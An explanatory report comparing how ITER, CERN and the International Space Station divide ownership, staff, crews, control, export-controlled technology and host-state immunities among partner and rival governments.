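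Since then the work has gone much better. ITER installed the sixth of the nine modules in July 2026, almost six months early, according to World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026). Europe's last vessel sector reached the site by early October. The seventh module followed on 25 and 26 November, according to Voltgrid News' *ITER Installs 7th of 9 Tokamak Modules in 1,400-Tonne Lift* (2026). ITER expects to install the last by mid-2027 and must then weld the nine sectors together, which will be the main test of the repaired edges.

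### Ownership and use of the space station

All ITER members get the full results, but what a partner may use on the space station depends on what it supplied. The memorandum between NASA and the Russian Space Agency sets out the shares.

| Partner | Its own laboratory space | Space in other partners' laboratories | Power and other resources outside the Russian segment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 100% | None by right | None by right, apart from specific exchanges with NASA |
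| United States | 97.7% | 46.7% of the European and Japanese laboratories | 76.6% |
| Japan | 51% | None by right | 12.8% |
| Europe | 51% | None by right | 8.3% |
| Canada | Has no laboratory | 2.3% of the American, European and Japanese space | 2.3% |

Europe and Japan each brought a laboratory to the International Space Station but not the power supply to run it. They give up nearly half their laboratory space in exchange for American electricity, cooling and overall management. Canada supplied the robotic arm that helped assemble the station, and receives a small share of everything outside the Russian segment.

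The percentages in the last column apply only to what remains after the station's own needs. NASA planned for its solar panels to produce 75 kilowatts on average. If running the station took 30 of these, NASA would get about 34.5 of the other 45 for experiments, Japan 5.8, Europe 3.7 and Canada 1. A partner may use its power in any laboratory where it has space, and may trade or sell any part of its allocation. The partners divide crew time and seats by similar rules.

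Russia is mostly outside this system. It keeps all its own laboratory space and, apart from some agreed exchanges, all the power it generates. This makes the division between the two main rivals much simpler than the one among the allies, since they have to work out what Russian power is worth in American laboratory space only when they choose to trade.

The partners also share the cost of running the station as a whole, including control centres and the delivery of crew and supplies. Russia covers the part that supports its own segment. The other four divide the rest in the same proportions as the power, so Europe owes 8.3 percent of it. Under the memorandum, the partners should keep payments between them to a minimum, and a partner can provide a service instead of paying what it owes.

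Europe has done this for years. It first flew cargo to the station in its own Automated Transfer Vehicle, and later built service modules for Orion, NASA's spacecraft for flights beyond Earth orbit. In October 2025 ESA invited companies to carry up to five tonnes of cargo to the station by 2028. No European company had a vehicle ready, so the contract would probably have gone to an American one. ESA cancelled the invitation in December and announced a different arrangement in January 2026, as European Spaceflight's *ESA Strikes New Deal with NASA for Its CSOC Commitments* reported. NASA will now accept, as part of Europe's payment, flights by new European capsules that can also bring cargo back to Earth. Two companies are developing the capsules, and demonstration flights are due by mid-2029. Europe can therefore cover part of its share of the running costs by funding a spacecraft industry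 it wanted anyway, while NASA accepts the risk that the capsules will be late.

If a partner fails to do its share, the partners meet to discuss what to do. They can cut its allocation, but no penalty is automatic.

Most partners own what their own industry built, but the station's first module, Zarya, is an exception. A Russian company built it and Russia launched it, but the United States paid for it, and the memorandum lists it among NASA's elements. Zarya is attached to Russian modules and provided power, propulsion and guidance during the early stages of assembly. By buying Zarya, NASA gained legal control of a working module without having to develop one. NASA did not know the module as well as the people who had designed it, so it presumably still needed the builder's help when something went wrong.

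### Mutual dependence and quality

Contributions in kind make it harder for a member to leave or for the others to expel it. If Japan had stopped making cable for the central solenoid, the American factory could not have wound the magnet, and the reactor cannot run without it. A member that leaves also loses, because the parts it spent years on are useless by themselves. The ITER treaty also bars withdrawal for the first ten years and holds a departing member to its share of the construction cost. Euronews' *Europe has cut ties with Russia — But not in nuclear fusion* (2026) noted that Russia still had a role in the project in September 2026, and these constraints may help explain why.

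The same dependence lets any sole supplier put pressure on the other members, because it can delay the whole project by delaying its part. Splitting a component between suppliers reduces this danger. When Europe wanted to give up two vessel sectors in 2016, Korea could take them because it was already making two of its own. But splitting the work meant the members had to pay to equip factories in two places for the same job.

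The vessel and the shields suggest that contributions in kind can lower quality, though they do not prove that this arrangement caused the defects. The same factories could have made the same mistakes under a contract with a single buyer, and the pandemic made inspections harder. But a central buyer could at least have stopped work or withheld payment on its own authority. At ITER, the faults in the edges were found only after three sectors had left the factory. The members still supply the parts in kind, so the improvement since 2024 suggests that better supervision can make up for much of this lack of control. In its annual report for 2023, ITER acknowledged that the new schedule "critically depends" on the members delivering good components on time.

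On the space station, each partner certifies the safety of its own elements to standards at least as strict as the common ones, and NASA certifies the station as a whole. NASA takes part in the partners' safety reviews, but for the Russian segment it relies heavily on what Russia reports. This has worked partly because each partner can repair or modify much of its own segment without touching anyone else's. ITER's partners have no such freedom, because an error in the edge of one sector can prevent the next from being welded to it.

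In both projects the suppliers wanted their parts to work, but some serious faults still went unnoticed for years. Inspectors would have a harder job with a supplier that might want to cheat, because it could design a fault to pass the agreed tests.

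## Staff posts, crews and control rooms

A government that doubts its partners' work can try to place its own people in the facility. They might bring useful knowledge home, notice when something is wrong, or operate the equipment themselves. How far the government can rely on them for this depends largely on who employs them and whose orders they follow. ITER employs its own staff, while most scientists at CERN work for universities and laboratories in their own countries, and the astronauts on the space station work for their national space agencies.

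### ITER's staff

The *Agreement on the Establishment of the ITER International Fusion Energy Organization* requires ITER to choose staff for their qualifications, "taking into account" a fair distribution of posts in relation to each member's contribution, which is a much weaker requirement than a quota. The Director-General appoints most staff, and the Council appoints senior staff from the Director-General's proposals. Contracts run for up to five years, and the Director-General can renew them.

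The treaty forbids staff to seek or accept instructions from any government, and the members promise not to try to influence them. An honest employee can cite the rule when refusing a request from home, and the Director-General can use it to discipline anyone who breaks it, though an engineer who quietly took advice from an embassy would be hard to catch. Under the ITER Organization's 2012 staff regulations, an employee could appeal to the tribunal of the International Labour Organization, a United Nations agency, so the case did not have to go before any member's courts.

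According to the European Commission, ITER would have directly employed only about half of its staff under the negotiators' draft rules, with the rest on secondment from jobs at home. The Council dropped the required proportion in 2008, and by the end of 2025 only 5 of ITER's 1,092 staff were secondees. Direct employment probably makes the staff more independent, since ITER pays them and decides on their promotion. Under the 2012 regulations, by contrast, a secondee's yearly appraisal went to the Domestic Agency and helped to determine the secondee's pay at home.

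Governments can still decide which of their citizens ITER can consider. Under the ITER Organization's *Recruitment process*, an applicant's Domestic Agency must "nominate" the application before it goes any further. A selection board then interviews some of the nominees, and the Director-General makes the final choice. A government can therefore block any of its citizens but can't make ITER hire one. It could also nominate only people it expects to be loyal.

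The 2012 regulations gave the home government another chance to intervene by letting it ask the Director-General for a consultation before a contract was renewed. They also listed a member's withdrawal from ITER as a reason its nationals might lose their jobs. Regardless of the treaty, an employee who hopes to work at home after ITER has a reason to stay on good terms with that government.

The staff numbers below come from the ITER Organization's *2025 Report on Human Resources* (2026). The last column counts project associates, who work for ITER but remain employees of an outside institute.

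| Member | Share of construction cost | Staff at end of 2025 | Share of staff | Staff if posts matched cost shares | Project associates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Europe | 45.5% | 684 | 62.6% | 496 | 25 |
| Russia | 9.1% | 103 | 9.4% | 99 | 16 |
| China | 9.1% | 100 | 9.2% | 99 | 15 |
| South Korea | 9.1% | 73 | 6.7% | 99 | 6 |
| Japan | 9.1% | 58 | 5.3% | 99 | 5 |
| United States | 9.1% | 42 | 3.8% | 99 | 0 |
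| India | 9.1% | 19 | 1.7% | 99 | 152 |
| Others | None | 13 | 1.2% | 0 | 0 |

At ITER, Russia and China have almost exactly as many staff as their cost shares would give them. The United States has fewer than half as many as its share would give it, and India has about a fifth. Japan is also well below its share, even though Europe agreed during the bargaining over ITER's site that Japan could exceed it. Europeans hold nearly 190 more posts than their cost share would give them. The main reason is probably ITER's location in France, since Europeans made 63 percent of the nominated applications in 2025.

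ITER has been trying to correct this, and 69 percent of the people it hired in 2025 came from outside the European Union. Keeping them can be harder. Almost a third of the Indian staff left that year, compared with fewer than 2 percent of the Russians. Judging by the 8.5 percent share of staff that the ITER Organization (2025) reported for Russia a year earlier, the number of Russians grew by about ten during 2025.

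These headcounts are a rough guide to influence, because a junior assistant counts the same as the Director-General. ITER has had four directors-general, and all seven members must agree on each appointment. Kaname Ikeda and Osamu Motojima were Japanese, because Europe had promised, when it won the site, to support a Japanese candidate. Bernard Bigot, who was French, replaced Motojima early, in March 2015. The schedule had slipped, and Fusion for Energy, Europe's Domestic Agency, attributed the early handover to the project's move from design to full construction.

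Bigot died in office on 14 May 2022, and his deputy, Eisuke Tada, took charge (ITER China, 2022). The Council interviewed the finalists and on 15 September unanimously chose Pietro Barabaschi, an Italian (ITER Organization, 2022). Russia and the United States thus agreed on a candidate less than seven months after Russia invaded Ukraine. The other members accepted Barabaschi even though he had worked for Europe's Domestic Agency. They may have cared more about finding someone who could finish the reactor than about his nationality, but no Russian, Chinese, American, Indian or Korean has yet held the post.

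ITER's members cannot give its staff orders, but they can jointly decide to cut posts. In June 2026 the ITER Council told the Director-General to reduce the staff, according to Renouveau & Démocratie, a union of European Union staff. The union objects to how ITER handled the cuts. ITER was planning for a shortfall of about 170 million euros a year, a fifth of its income, and expected to lose 6 to 8 percent of its posts, or roughly 65 to 87 people.

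At the same meeting the Council approved new staff regulations, which cut combined notice and compensation from 18 months' pay to 12 for employees with at least twelve years of service. The regulations took effect on 1 July, and ITER issued the dismissals on 31 July. All seven members must consent to staff regulations, so no government could have changed them alone to punish a rival's nationals. But staff who have seen how quickly the members can change dismissal terms may be more reluctant to annoy member governments.

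### Visiting scientists at ITER and CERN

India has only 19 staff at ITER, but it also has 152 project associates. The total of 171 is higher than any other member's except Europe's. Under the rules set out in *ITER Project Associates* (Frentz, 2023), an institute in a member country lends ITER an employee, normally for up to four years, with a possible extension of two. The institute keeps paying the salary, which ITER may reimburse, and ITER can add an allowance of up to 5,000 euros a month. Associates do not have the legal immunities of ITER staff.

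The scheme is designed to spread knowledge by giving associates practical experience of building a reactor, which they can later use in their own country's fusion programme. They get much less authority, since the ITER Organization's *ITER Project Associates* limits them to "non-core and non-managerial" work. They too must refuse instructions from governments, which is awkward because their employer may be a government laboratory that keeps paying them and will probably decide on their next job.

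CERN's staff run the accelerators, but most of the scientists who work on the experiments are "users", employed by universities and laboratories around the world. They build detectors and analyse the data, often from their home institutions. A country can therefore learn a great deal from CERN without a vote or anyone on the staff.

Visiting scientists' access to CERN is less secure than that of its staff, because it depends on CERN's relations with their country or institute. Scientists at Russian institutes lost access when CERN let its agreement with Russia lapse. Visiting scientists help to run the detectors, but CERN's staff run the accelerator that supplies the particles.

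### Crews on the space station

Astronauts can keep their ties to their governments. Under the 1998 memorandum between NASA and the Russian Space Agency, each agency pays its own astronauts and trains the other's without charge. Each partner proposes its own candidates to a panel of all five partners, which decides by consensus whether they meet the common medical and training standards. A partner can therefore object to a rival's astronaut, but it can't choose a different one.

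While the International Space Station had a crew of three, NASA and the Russian agency were each to have half of the seats, averaged over successive crews because three seats don't divide equally. They also split the crew's working time equally, after setting aside time for assembly and maintenance. Both agencies' shares could shrink as the other partners began sending astronauts, but the two would keep equal numbers of seats, and every crew would include at least one person from each.

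In a crew of seven, Russia has three seats and three people's working time for its own modules. The other partners share the remaining four seats and four people's time. They set aside the time needed to maintain the station, then divide the rest in the same proportions as they divide electricity, of which NASA gets about three-quarters. They divide their seats in these proportions too. Over ten crews of seven, Russia would fill 30 seats, the United States about 31, Japan 5, Europe 3 and Canada 1.

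This gives Russia 43 percent of the seats, nearly as many as the United States has. Europe and Japan each supplied a laboratory but get far fewer seats than Russia, which supplied a segment that needs its own crew.

Once aboard, the astronauts work as one team with one commander and one timetable, mostly in English. The commander enforces the safety and security rules on behalf of all the partners. An American may have to follow a Russian commander's orders, or the reverse. The partners made this easier by approving in advance a code of conduct that sets out the chain of command and how it relates to managers on the ground.

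The American and Russian segments of the International Space Station depend on each other, and running them takes at least one person from each country. Suppose each country used only its own spacecraft, with all the Americans flying on SpaceX's Crew Dragon and all the Russians on Soyuz. If a fault grounded Crew Dragon and the Americans on the station had to come home before it could fly again, nobody would be left to operate the American segment. The same could happen to the Russian segment if Soyuz stopped flying.

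NASA and the Russian agency therefore agreed in 2022 that each would carry one of the other's astronauts on its flights, without payment. NASA had previously paid for seats on Soyuz, including in the nine years after the space shuttle retired in 2011, when it had no crewed spacecraft of its own. In July 2026 the heads of the two agencies extended the exchange to 2030, when the partners plan to stop operating the station (*Russia Agrees to ISS Operations, Seat-Swaps, Through 2030*, 2026). Until then, Russia had committed to the station only until 2028.

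The agreement came at the launch of a Soyuz that carried the American Anil Menon and two Russians. They joined a Crew Dragon crew of two Americans, a European and the Russian Andrey Fedyaev. The combined crew of seven had three Russians and four from the other partners, as the 1998 formula provides.

The exchange is meant to keep the station running, but it also ensures that both governments have someone aboard. If one side's crew did something unusual, somebody from the other side would probably notice. ITER offers a weaker guarantee of presence, because no rule requires a Russian or an American to be on duty at any given time.

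### Houston and Moscow

Most of the station's operation happens on the ground, where NASA has a control centre in Houston and the Russian agency has one in Moscow. Under the memorandum, Houston can command the station as a whole and runs the American modules. Moscow runs the Russian modules and can perform functions for the whole station where the two agencies agree. Europe, Japan and Canada have their own teams to operate what they supplied.

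Whole-station control includes managing the station's orbit, its orientation and any rescue of the crew. The two centres need each other most for these functions. Houston normally relies on the Russian engines to raise the orbit, and if Moscow moved the station on its own, it would also be moving American modules whose systems Houston runs.

Each side also planned its own relay satellites and ground stations for sending commands, which makes it harder for one side to cut the other off. The agencies exchange liaison staff, who can quickly explain a decision and pass on a partner's worries, but their presence does not give their agency control of the other's equipment.

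Russia therefore has real control over part of the station's operations, which no outside country has at CERN. It keeps that control because neither NASA nor Russia can simply take over the other's segment. The drawback is that an operation involving both segments may need two teams of controllers, in different countries, to act at the right time.

ITER chose a single main control room, in a building the organisation took over in September 2025. Russians, Chinese and Americans may all work there, but they will answer to the same Director-General, and none of their governments will have its own control room for running part of the reactor.

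## Export controls and technology that partners withhold

A partner can supply a working module without explaining how to build one. This mattered on the space station because rocket engines and guidance systems are closely related to missile technology, and neither Washington nor Moscow wanted to teach the other how to build them. The partners therefore agreed on what each had to disclose for the station to work, and let each partner's own laws govern any further disclosure.

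### What the treaties require partners to share

Article 19 of the space station agreement, which the Government of Canada reproduces, requires each partner to transfer the technical data and goods that its agency's share of the work makes necessary. Both sides must consider the transfer necessary, however, so a partner that wants to keep something back can reply that the other does not need it. The conditions depend on the type of data:

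- Partners normally transfer data for interfaces, integration and safety without restrictions.
- If one of those purposes requires detailed design or manufacturing data, or the software that goes with it, the supplier must still transfer it but may mark it. The recipient may then use it only for station work, and needs written permission for anything else.
- A supplier can mark trade secrets in the same way.
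- Classified data moves only if both sides agree, and the recipient must protect it at least as strictly as the supplier does.

If a Russian engine shakes the International Space Station, NASA needs to know how hard the engine pushes and when it will fire, which is ordinary integration data. If the shaking threatens to crack a joint, NASA may also need drawings of the engine's mounting. Russia could mark these drawings as restricted, and NASA could not then pass them to an American rocket company for another project. NASA would have to keep protecting the drawings even if one of the two countries left the station.

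Partners also have some protection when they use one another's equipment. A partner may protect the confidentiality of its experimental data when the data passes through another's communications network. For patent purposes, an invention counts as made in the country that registered the module, so anything invented in the Japanese laboratory counts as invented in Japan. If an American invents something in a Russian module, Russia generally cannot use its secrecy laws to stop the inventor from applying for a US patent.

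The biggest exception is that no partner has to transfer anything if doing so would break its own laws. A government can tighten those laws after signing, which reduces what it has to transfer without amending the agreement. But the partners could hardly have avoided this exception, since American negotiators had no power to promise that NASA would ignore laws passed by Congress.

The *Agreement on the Establishment of the ITER International Fusion Energy Organization* provides for much more sharing. Under Article 10, the members support the widest appropriate sharing of the information they generate, on equal terms for all seven. ITER must publish its scientific results after allowing a reasonable time to protect inventions. But Article 20 contains the same exception for national export controls.

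Article 20 also requires members to use anything they receive or generate through ITER only for peaceful purposes, and bars them from passing it to outsiders for weapons. These limits do not apply to technology a member developed independently. A member that already made superconducting magnets for its navy could therefore continue, but it could not improve them with a technique learned from another member through ITER. It would be difficult to prove where its engineers had learned the technique, and Article 20 provides for consultations and a common policy but not inspections.

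### Interface control documents

Engineers apply these principles through interface control documents. Each one specifies what must match where two pieces of equipment meet, and what may pass between them. NASA and the Russian Space Agency sign these documents jointly and can change them only through a process that the station's control board approves.

For example, the American modules run at about 120 volts and the Russian ones at 28, so power passing between them has to go through a converter. An interface document for the Russian side of a converter would give the shape of the plug, the purpose of each pin, the permitted voltage range, the maximum current, and how quickly the power must cut off after a short circuit. If the maximum were 50 amps at 28 volts, the American engineers would know that the connection had to supply at most 1,400 watts. They could choose their cables and fuses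 without knowing anything about the Russian batteries.

The table shows how this works for typical connections.

| Connection | What both sides must know | What the supplier can usually keep to itself |
|---|---|---|
| Docking port | Dimensions, position of latches and seals, the loads it can bear | How the supplier makes the metal and the seals |
| Electricity | Voltage, maximum current, behaviour in a fault | Design of the batteries and control circuits |
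| Data | Format and timing of messages, effect of each command | The program that carries out the command |
| Engine | Thrust, direction, firing times, where the exhaust goes | The design of the pumps and combustion chamber |

The agencies also need evidence that the equipment matches the documents. Each must keep the test procedures and results that verify its side of an interface, and provide them on request. Each must also let the other's representatives attend its tests when their work requires it. The agencies exchange agreed lists of commands and samples of the data their equipment sends, so that each can check that its computers can communicate with the other's.

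Agencies must disclose more for training, because an astronaut may have to operate a module that another country built. Each agency therefore supplies simulators and mathematical models of its modules. A model can reproduce a module's response to a closing valve without including the valve's drawings. It still reveals something about the module's performance, and a more accurate model reveals more.

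NASA also has a say in what the Russian modules must do as a group, because it and the Russian space agency jointly sign a specification for the whole Russian segment. Russia writes the specifications for its individual hardware and software, which must meet the joint requirements.

### American arms-export rules

The United States controls exports of space technology under two sets of rules. The State Department administers the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, which cover weapons and military technology, including launch vehicles and some spacecraft. The Commerce Department administers a less strict set for goods with both civilian and military uses. Sharing controlled information with a foreigner also counts as an export, wherever it happens, so an engineer in Houston who shows a Russian colleague a controlled diagram has exported it.

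These rules caused trouble on the station partly because Article 19 requires only governments and their space agencies to share data. For exchanges between companies, the governments promised only their best efforts, and national law applies in full. But most of the people who operated the station for NASA were contractors. Before they could discuss technical details with foreign partners, they needed technical assistance agreements, which the State Department had to approve. The partners objected to signing these agreements because they considered them redundant.

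The International Space Station Independent Safety Task Force (2007), in a review ordered by Congress, called the arms-export rules a threat to the station's safe operation. It wanted the State Department to exempt NASA's contractors by that summer so they could train with European controllers before the first flight of Europe's cargo ship. FlightGlobal quoted a Boeing manager who thought the rules were irrelevant because the station's technology was already 20 years old.

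American regulators later moved some of the station's technical data under the Commerce Department's export rules and created a separate category for station hardware and data. According to NASA's Office of Inspector General (2024), this simplified exchanges with the partners.

The best figures on delay come from NASA's other projects. *NASA's International Partnerships* (2016), by the NASA Office of Inspector General, found that an export licence could take up to six months and a technical assistance agreement up to another six. A smaller satellite mission needed 20 to 30 of these agreements, and the James Webb Space Telescope, which NASA built with Europe and Canada, needed at least 200. Officials could process many at once, so the total delay was shorter than the sum of the individual waits, but engineers could not hold the discussions each agreement covered until it was approved.

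Thirteen of the 15 foreign space agencies that the auditors consulted named the export rules as an obstacle. NASA engineers described cases where they knew how to fix a partner's faulty hardware but could not tell the partner. Managers sometimes had to ask foreign colleagues to leave meetings. In one project, a German official gave NASA a technical document, and NASA staff went through the lengthy process of getting a licence to return it, although they did not need one.

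Misunderstanding export rules can damage a joint project. In July 2005, Japan launched Astro-E2, an X-ray satellite it had developed with NASA. About three weeks later, the cooling system of its main instrument failed, leaving the instrument useless. NASA's investigators found that the team had not carried out its plan for sharing data, mainly because people misunderstood what the arms export rules allowed, and they listed this as a contributing factor. The rules had made it harder for the two teams to fit the instrument into the satellite correctly.

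The caution is understandable, since breaking the arms rules can bring a fine of up to a million dollars or 20 years in prison for each violation. The rules are also confusing. The service module of NASA's Orion spacecraft consists of a European section and an American adapter. As of October 2022, the Commerce Department's rules covered each part separately, but the State Department's rules covered the assembled module.

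Export-control reforms that began in 2013 had mixed results. A NASA export official estimated that most of the Webb telescope's agreements would have been unnecessary under the new rules. But several export specialists later told the auditors that the reforms had made the process more complicated, because parts of a single spacecraft could now come under different sets of rules. The auditors' later report found that a licence could still take up to four months. Clearing a partner's astronaut to work with NASA on a particular programme could take up to eight months. Japan decided not to send an astronaut to Houston to prepare for a planned station near the Moon, because the astronaut would not have had access to NASA's spacecraft systems.

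Most of these cases involved allies, and there is little reason to expect faster treatment for a rival. NASA requires a written plan for controlling technology transfers whenever it works with a country that is neither in NATO nor a major ally. The audits measured the burden of the rules but did not estimate how much sensitive technology the rules kept from leaking, so the delays alone do not show that the controls were a mistake.

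### The law against paying Russia

Congress also tried to use NASA's payments to influence Russia. In December 1993, NASA agreed to pay the Russian Space Agency $100 million for the 1994 financial year and another $300 million through 1997. The agreement, which *U.S.-Russian Cooperation in Space* reproduces, covered American visits to the Russian station Mir and preparations for the joint station. Later in the decade, American officials accused Russian organisations of helping Iran develop missiles.

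The Iran Nonproliferation Act of 2000 stopped NASA from making new payments to the Russian space agency for work on the International Space Station unless the president certified that Russia was making a sustained effort to prevent transfers of weapons technology to Iran, and that no organisation under the agency had made any in the past year. NASA could still honour contracts from before 1999, and it could pay to prevent an imminent loss of life aboard the station.

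At first this caused NASA few problems, because Russia had already promised a series of Soyuz flights without further payment, but that promise was due to run out in 2006. By then the shuttle *Columbia* had broken up, killing its crew, and the government had decided to retire the other shuttles. NASA would soon have no way of getting astronauts to the station except Soyuz, and no president had made the certification.

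Congress relented in 2005 and amended the law to let NASA buy Russian flights and services for the station until the beginning of 2012. American replacements for the shuttle were late, so Congress extended the exemption to mid-2016 and then to the end of 2020. The ban remained in place for other purposes, but it put much less pressure on Russia through the station. If the United States had refused to pay, Russia would have lost some income, but NASA would have lost access to a laboratory on which it had spent tens of billions of dollars.

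### The Wolf Amendment

American policy towards China has been much stricter. Since 2011, the Wolf Amendment, a clause in NASA's annual funding laws, has barred the agency from spending money to "collaborate, or coordinate bilaterally in any way with China". The ban also covers Chinese-owned companies. NASA can make exceptions through a certification process, but in 2016 only one of its more than 750 active agreements worldwide was with China, according to its auditors.

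The word "bilaterally" in the amendment leaves some room for meetings and projects that include other countries. The amendment has never kept the United States out of ITER, which is multilateral and gets its American funding through the Department of Energy.

The restriction was still in force in 2026, and in June the Washington Examiner's *Stop letting China exploit NASA research* (2026) called for stricter enforcement. In August, *Proposed US rule barring China science collaboration sparks outcry from US scientists* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, relayed a Washington Post report that the White House budget office had proposed a rule that would in effect extend the ban to all federal agencies and to scientists with federal funding. The proposal drew nearly half a million public comments, and about 88 percent of the 50,000 that the Post analysed were negative. The government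 had planned to apply the rule from October, but a temporary funding law delayed it until December. If the final rule keeps the word "bilateral", American work at ITER might fall outside it, though American scientists could still find it harder to prepare that work with Chinese colleagues.

Congress probably treated Russia and China differently partly because of timing. By the time it restricted payments to Russia, Russian modules were already in orbit or close to launch, and NASA could not run the station without them. NASA had no comparable project with China in 2011, so a ban did little immediate harm.

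### When a partner needs to know what is inside

Withholding a design works well when the partner cares only about what the equipment does. NASA does not need to know how a Russian air purifier works if it can measure the carbon dioxide in the cabin. If the purifier fails, the crew will notice and can usually switch to another. The safety task force found that the American and Russian systems for life support, guidance and transport used different hardware and designs, which gave the station strong backups. Each side could therefore accept knowing little about the other's equipment.

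An interface test is much less useful against a partner that might cheat. Suppose a manufacturer builds a computer to shut down whenever it receives a secret code. If the code is 64 bits long, there are about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possibilities, and a tester who tried a million a second would need about 585,000 years to try them all. The computer would therefore pass every practical interface test. Inspectors would have a better chance of finding the code by examining the program and the chips, but the manufacturer would then have to hand over the information it wanted to withhold.

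A backup also does not help when the partner has no other way to check the equipment's answer. An information barrier for nuclear warheads has this problem. If the warhead's owner built the equipment, the owner could have programmed it to show "yes" for any object it chose. Even if the two sides agreed on every plug, cable and display, the inspectors would still not know whether to believe the result. If the inspectors built the equipment themselves, the owner would want to look inside to make sure that it was not recording the warhead's secrets.

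## Host states, immunities and the choice of site

The government of the country where a shared laboratory stands controls the police, the borders and the power lines. It could search the building, seize the equipment or keep a rival's scientists out. Before committing money and equipment, the other governments therefore usually want the host to promise in a treaty not to interfere with the laboratory.

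### CERN's agreements with Switzerland and France

CERN signed its first host-state agreement with Switzerland. The Swiss Federal Council's *Accord entre le Conseil Fédéral Suisse et l’Organisation Européenne pour la Recherche* (1955) is short and contains most of the promises usual in such agreements.

| Subject | What Switzerland promised | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Legal personality | CERN can act in its own name under Swiss law | None stated |
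| Premises | No Swiss official may enter without the Director-General's consent | Covers buildings, enclosed land and underground installations |
| Archives | Nobody may search or seize documents that CERN owns or holds | None stated |
| Courts | Nobody can sue CERN, and no authority can search or confiscate its property | CERN's Council can waive this, and CERN must offer another way to settle contract disputes |
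| Tax and customs | CERN pays no tax on its buildings or equipment and gets customs relief | CERN still pays for public services |
| Entry | Switzerland eases entry for delegates, staff and anyone CERN invites | Swiss security |
| Communications | No censorship, and delegates may use codes and sealed bags | None stated |

The limit on the premises dates from letters that CERN and the Swiss Federal Council exchanged in 1973.

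Switzerland's promise to allow entry is especially valuable for rivals because it covers delegates of member states, whatever their country's relations with Switzerland, and people of any nationality whom CERN invites. In an international crisis, CERN's foreign staff get the same help to go home as diplomats.

CERN staff are immune only for what they say and do as part of their jobs. If a technician injured a colleague by ignoring a safety rule at work, a Swiss court could try the technician only after the Director-General had waived the immunity. The Director-General must waive it if it would obstruct justice and the waiver would not harm CERN's interests. The Council decides whether to waive the Director-General's own immunity.

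CERN later expanded into France, first onto 40 hectares next to the Swiss site and then, for a much larger accelerator, onto another 411. In *Rapport fait au nom de la Commission des Affaires étrangères*, the French senator Taittinger (1972) explained that France's original 1965 agreement with CERN had protected it only on the land it leased. The revised agreement gave CERN legal status throughout France, with protections similar to those it had in Switzerland.

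France and Switzerland also needed an agreement with each other, because the border runs through CERN's site. Under the Swiss Federal Council's *Convention entre le Conseil fédéral de la Confédération suisse et le Gouvernement* (1965), Swiss law applies on the Swiss side and French law on the French side, except where the agreements with CERN provide otherwise. Police normally stay on their own side. In an urgent case they may cross to arrest someone for an offence committed on their side, but they must hand the suspect over to the other country's police.

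Until 2014, a firm that maintained CERN equipment on both sides of the French-Swiss border had to deal with two sets of labour law. Since then, France and Switzerland have applied to each such contract the pay, hours and safety rules of the country where CERN expects most of the work to be done.

### What the host can still do

Both of CERN's host states, Switzerland and France, kept the right to protect their own security. Article 26 of Switzerland's agreement with CERN preserves its right to take "toutes les précautions utiles" (all useful precautions) for its security. Switzerland must then contact CERN as quickly as circumstances allow to agree on how to protect CERN's interests. The wording seems to let Switzerland act before it contacts CERN. France's agreement with CERN has a similar clause, and in their convention with each other, the two hosts accept that each will take whatever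 security measures it thinks necessary.

Switzerland could use this clause to refuse entry to a physicist it suspected of spying, despite its promise to ease entry. The clause is also part of the legal basis for safety oversight. Until 2011, the French and Swiss authorities supervised radiation safety at CERN under two separate legal systems. An agreement signed in 2010 gave them a common one, according to *France signs a tripartite agreement with CERN and Switzerland*, from ASN, then France's nuclear regulator. The agreement's final text (Swiss Federal Council, 2010) cites Article 26.

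A host can also do considerable harm without entering the premises. The 1955 agreement does not guarantee electricity or water, and an accelerator cannot run without power. CERN may hold and spend any currency, but the agreement does not oblige a Swiss bank or supplier to do business with it. Swiss sanctions on a member state could make it hard for Swiss companies to work on that member's equipment, even while its delegates still attended meetings.

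The host also learns a lot about the people who work there. CERN regularly gives Switzerland a list of its staff and their families, with their dates of birth, nationalities and Swiss addresses, and each employee's grade.

If CERN and Switzerland disagree about their agreement, either can take the dispute to a tribunal of three. Each side appoints one member, and these two choose the third. If they can't agree, they ask the president of the International Court of Justice to choose. Either side can also ask to revise the agreement and, if the talks fail, end it with two years' notice. CERN could hardly move a particle accelerator in that time, though it might be long enough to move an office. Switzerland's best reason to keep its promises is probably that it wants to go on hosting the many other international organisations in Geneva.

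### French law at ITER

ITER has immunities on the territory of all seven members, which it describes as a protection against undue influence from any one of them. Six members grant these immunities under a common agreement, and the United States grants them under its own law. ITER's Headquarters Agreement with France contains most of the promises that Switzerland made to CERN (text in Journal officiel de la République française, *Décret no 2008-334 du 11 avril 2008*, 2008).

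ITER is a nuclear installation, and its members accepted a large exception to its immunities. Article 14 of the *Agreement on the Establishment of the ITER International Fusion Energy Organization* requires ITER to obey French law on health and safety, nuclear safety, radiation, licensing, nuclear substances, the environment and protection from malicious acts. Article 12 grants the immunities and specifies that they do not reduce this duty.

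French inspectors therefore have much easier access to ITER than Swiss officials have to CERN. The Headquarters Agreement provided for five to ten nuclear safety inspections a year, some of them unannounced. The Director-General counts as having consented to all of these in advance. If inspectors find a fault, they can come back as often as they need until both sides agree that ITER has fixed it.

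France can also stop the reactor. If it thinks ITER is breaking the rules, it tells ITER what to correct and sets a deadline. If they find no solution in time, France can impose temporary measures and, in an emergency, order ITER to suspend operation. France need not wait for the deadline when a danger is serious and imminent. ITER can take the dispute to arbitration, but the reactor would presumably stay off in the meantime.

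The regulator, ASN, has already used its authority during construction. *Tokamak assembly hold point* (Perrier, 2022) explains that nuclear projects have checkpoints they can pass only with the regulator's permission. ITER expected permission to begin assembling the reactor on 1 February 2022, but ASN refused it a week earlier. It wanted more evidence about the misshapen vessel sectors, the strength of the building and the protection of people from radiation.

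By the end of 2025 ITER had lowered three of the nine sectors into the pit, but it needs authorisation from ASNR, the regulator that replaced ASN in 2025, before it can assemble them into a vessel. According to ASNR, ITER planned to apply in 2026. ASNR carried out five inspections in 2025, the minimum in the original agreement. It found that ITER had not finished reorganising its safety work and was paying too little attention to the effects of its many technical changes.

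The regulator also showed flexibility in April 2026, when it agreed to exempt the vessel from the rules for pressure equipment because the main forces on it will be electromagnetic. ASNR's *Décision nº 2026-DC-042 de l’Autorité de sûreté nucléaire et de radioprotection* (2026) set conditions, including independent checks on how ITER makes, installs and repairs the vessel. ITER could have appealed within two months, but only to the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court. China, Russia and the United States therefore share ownership of a machine under safety conditions that are set by a French agency and that only a French court can review.

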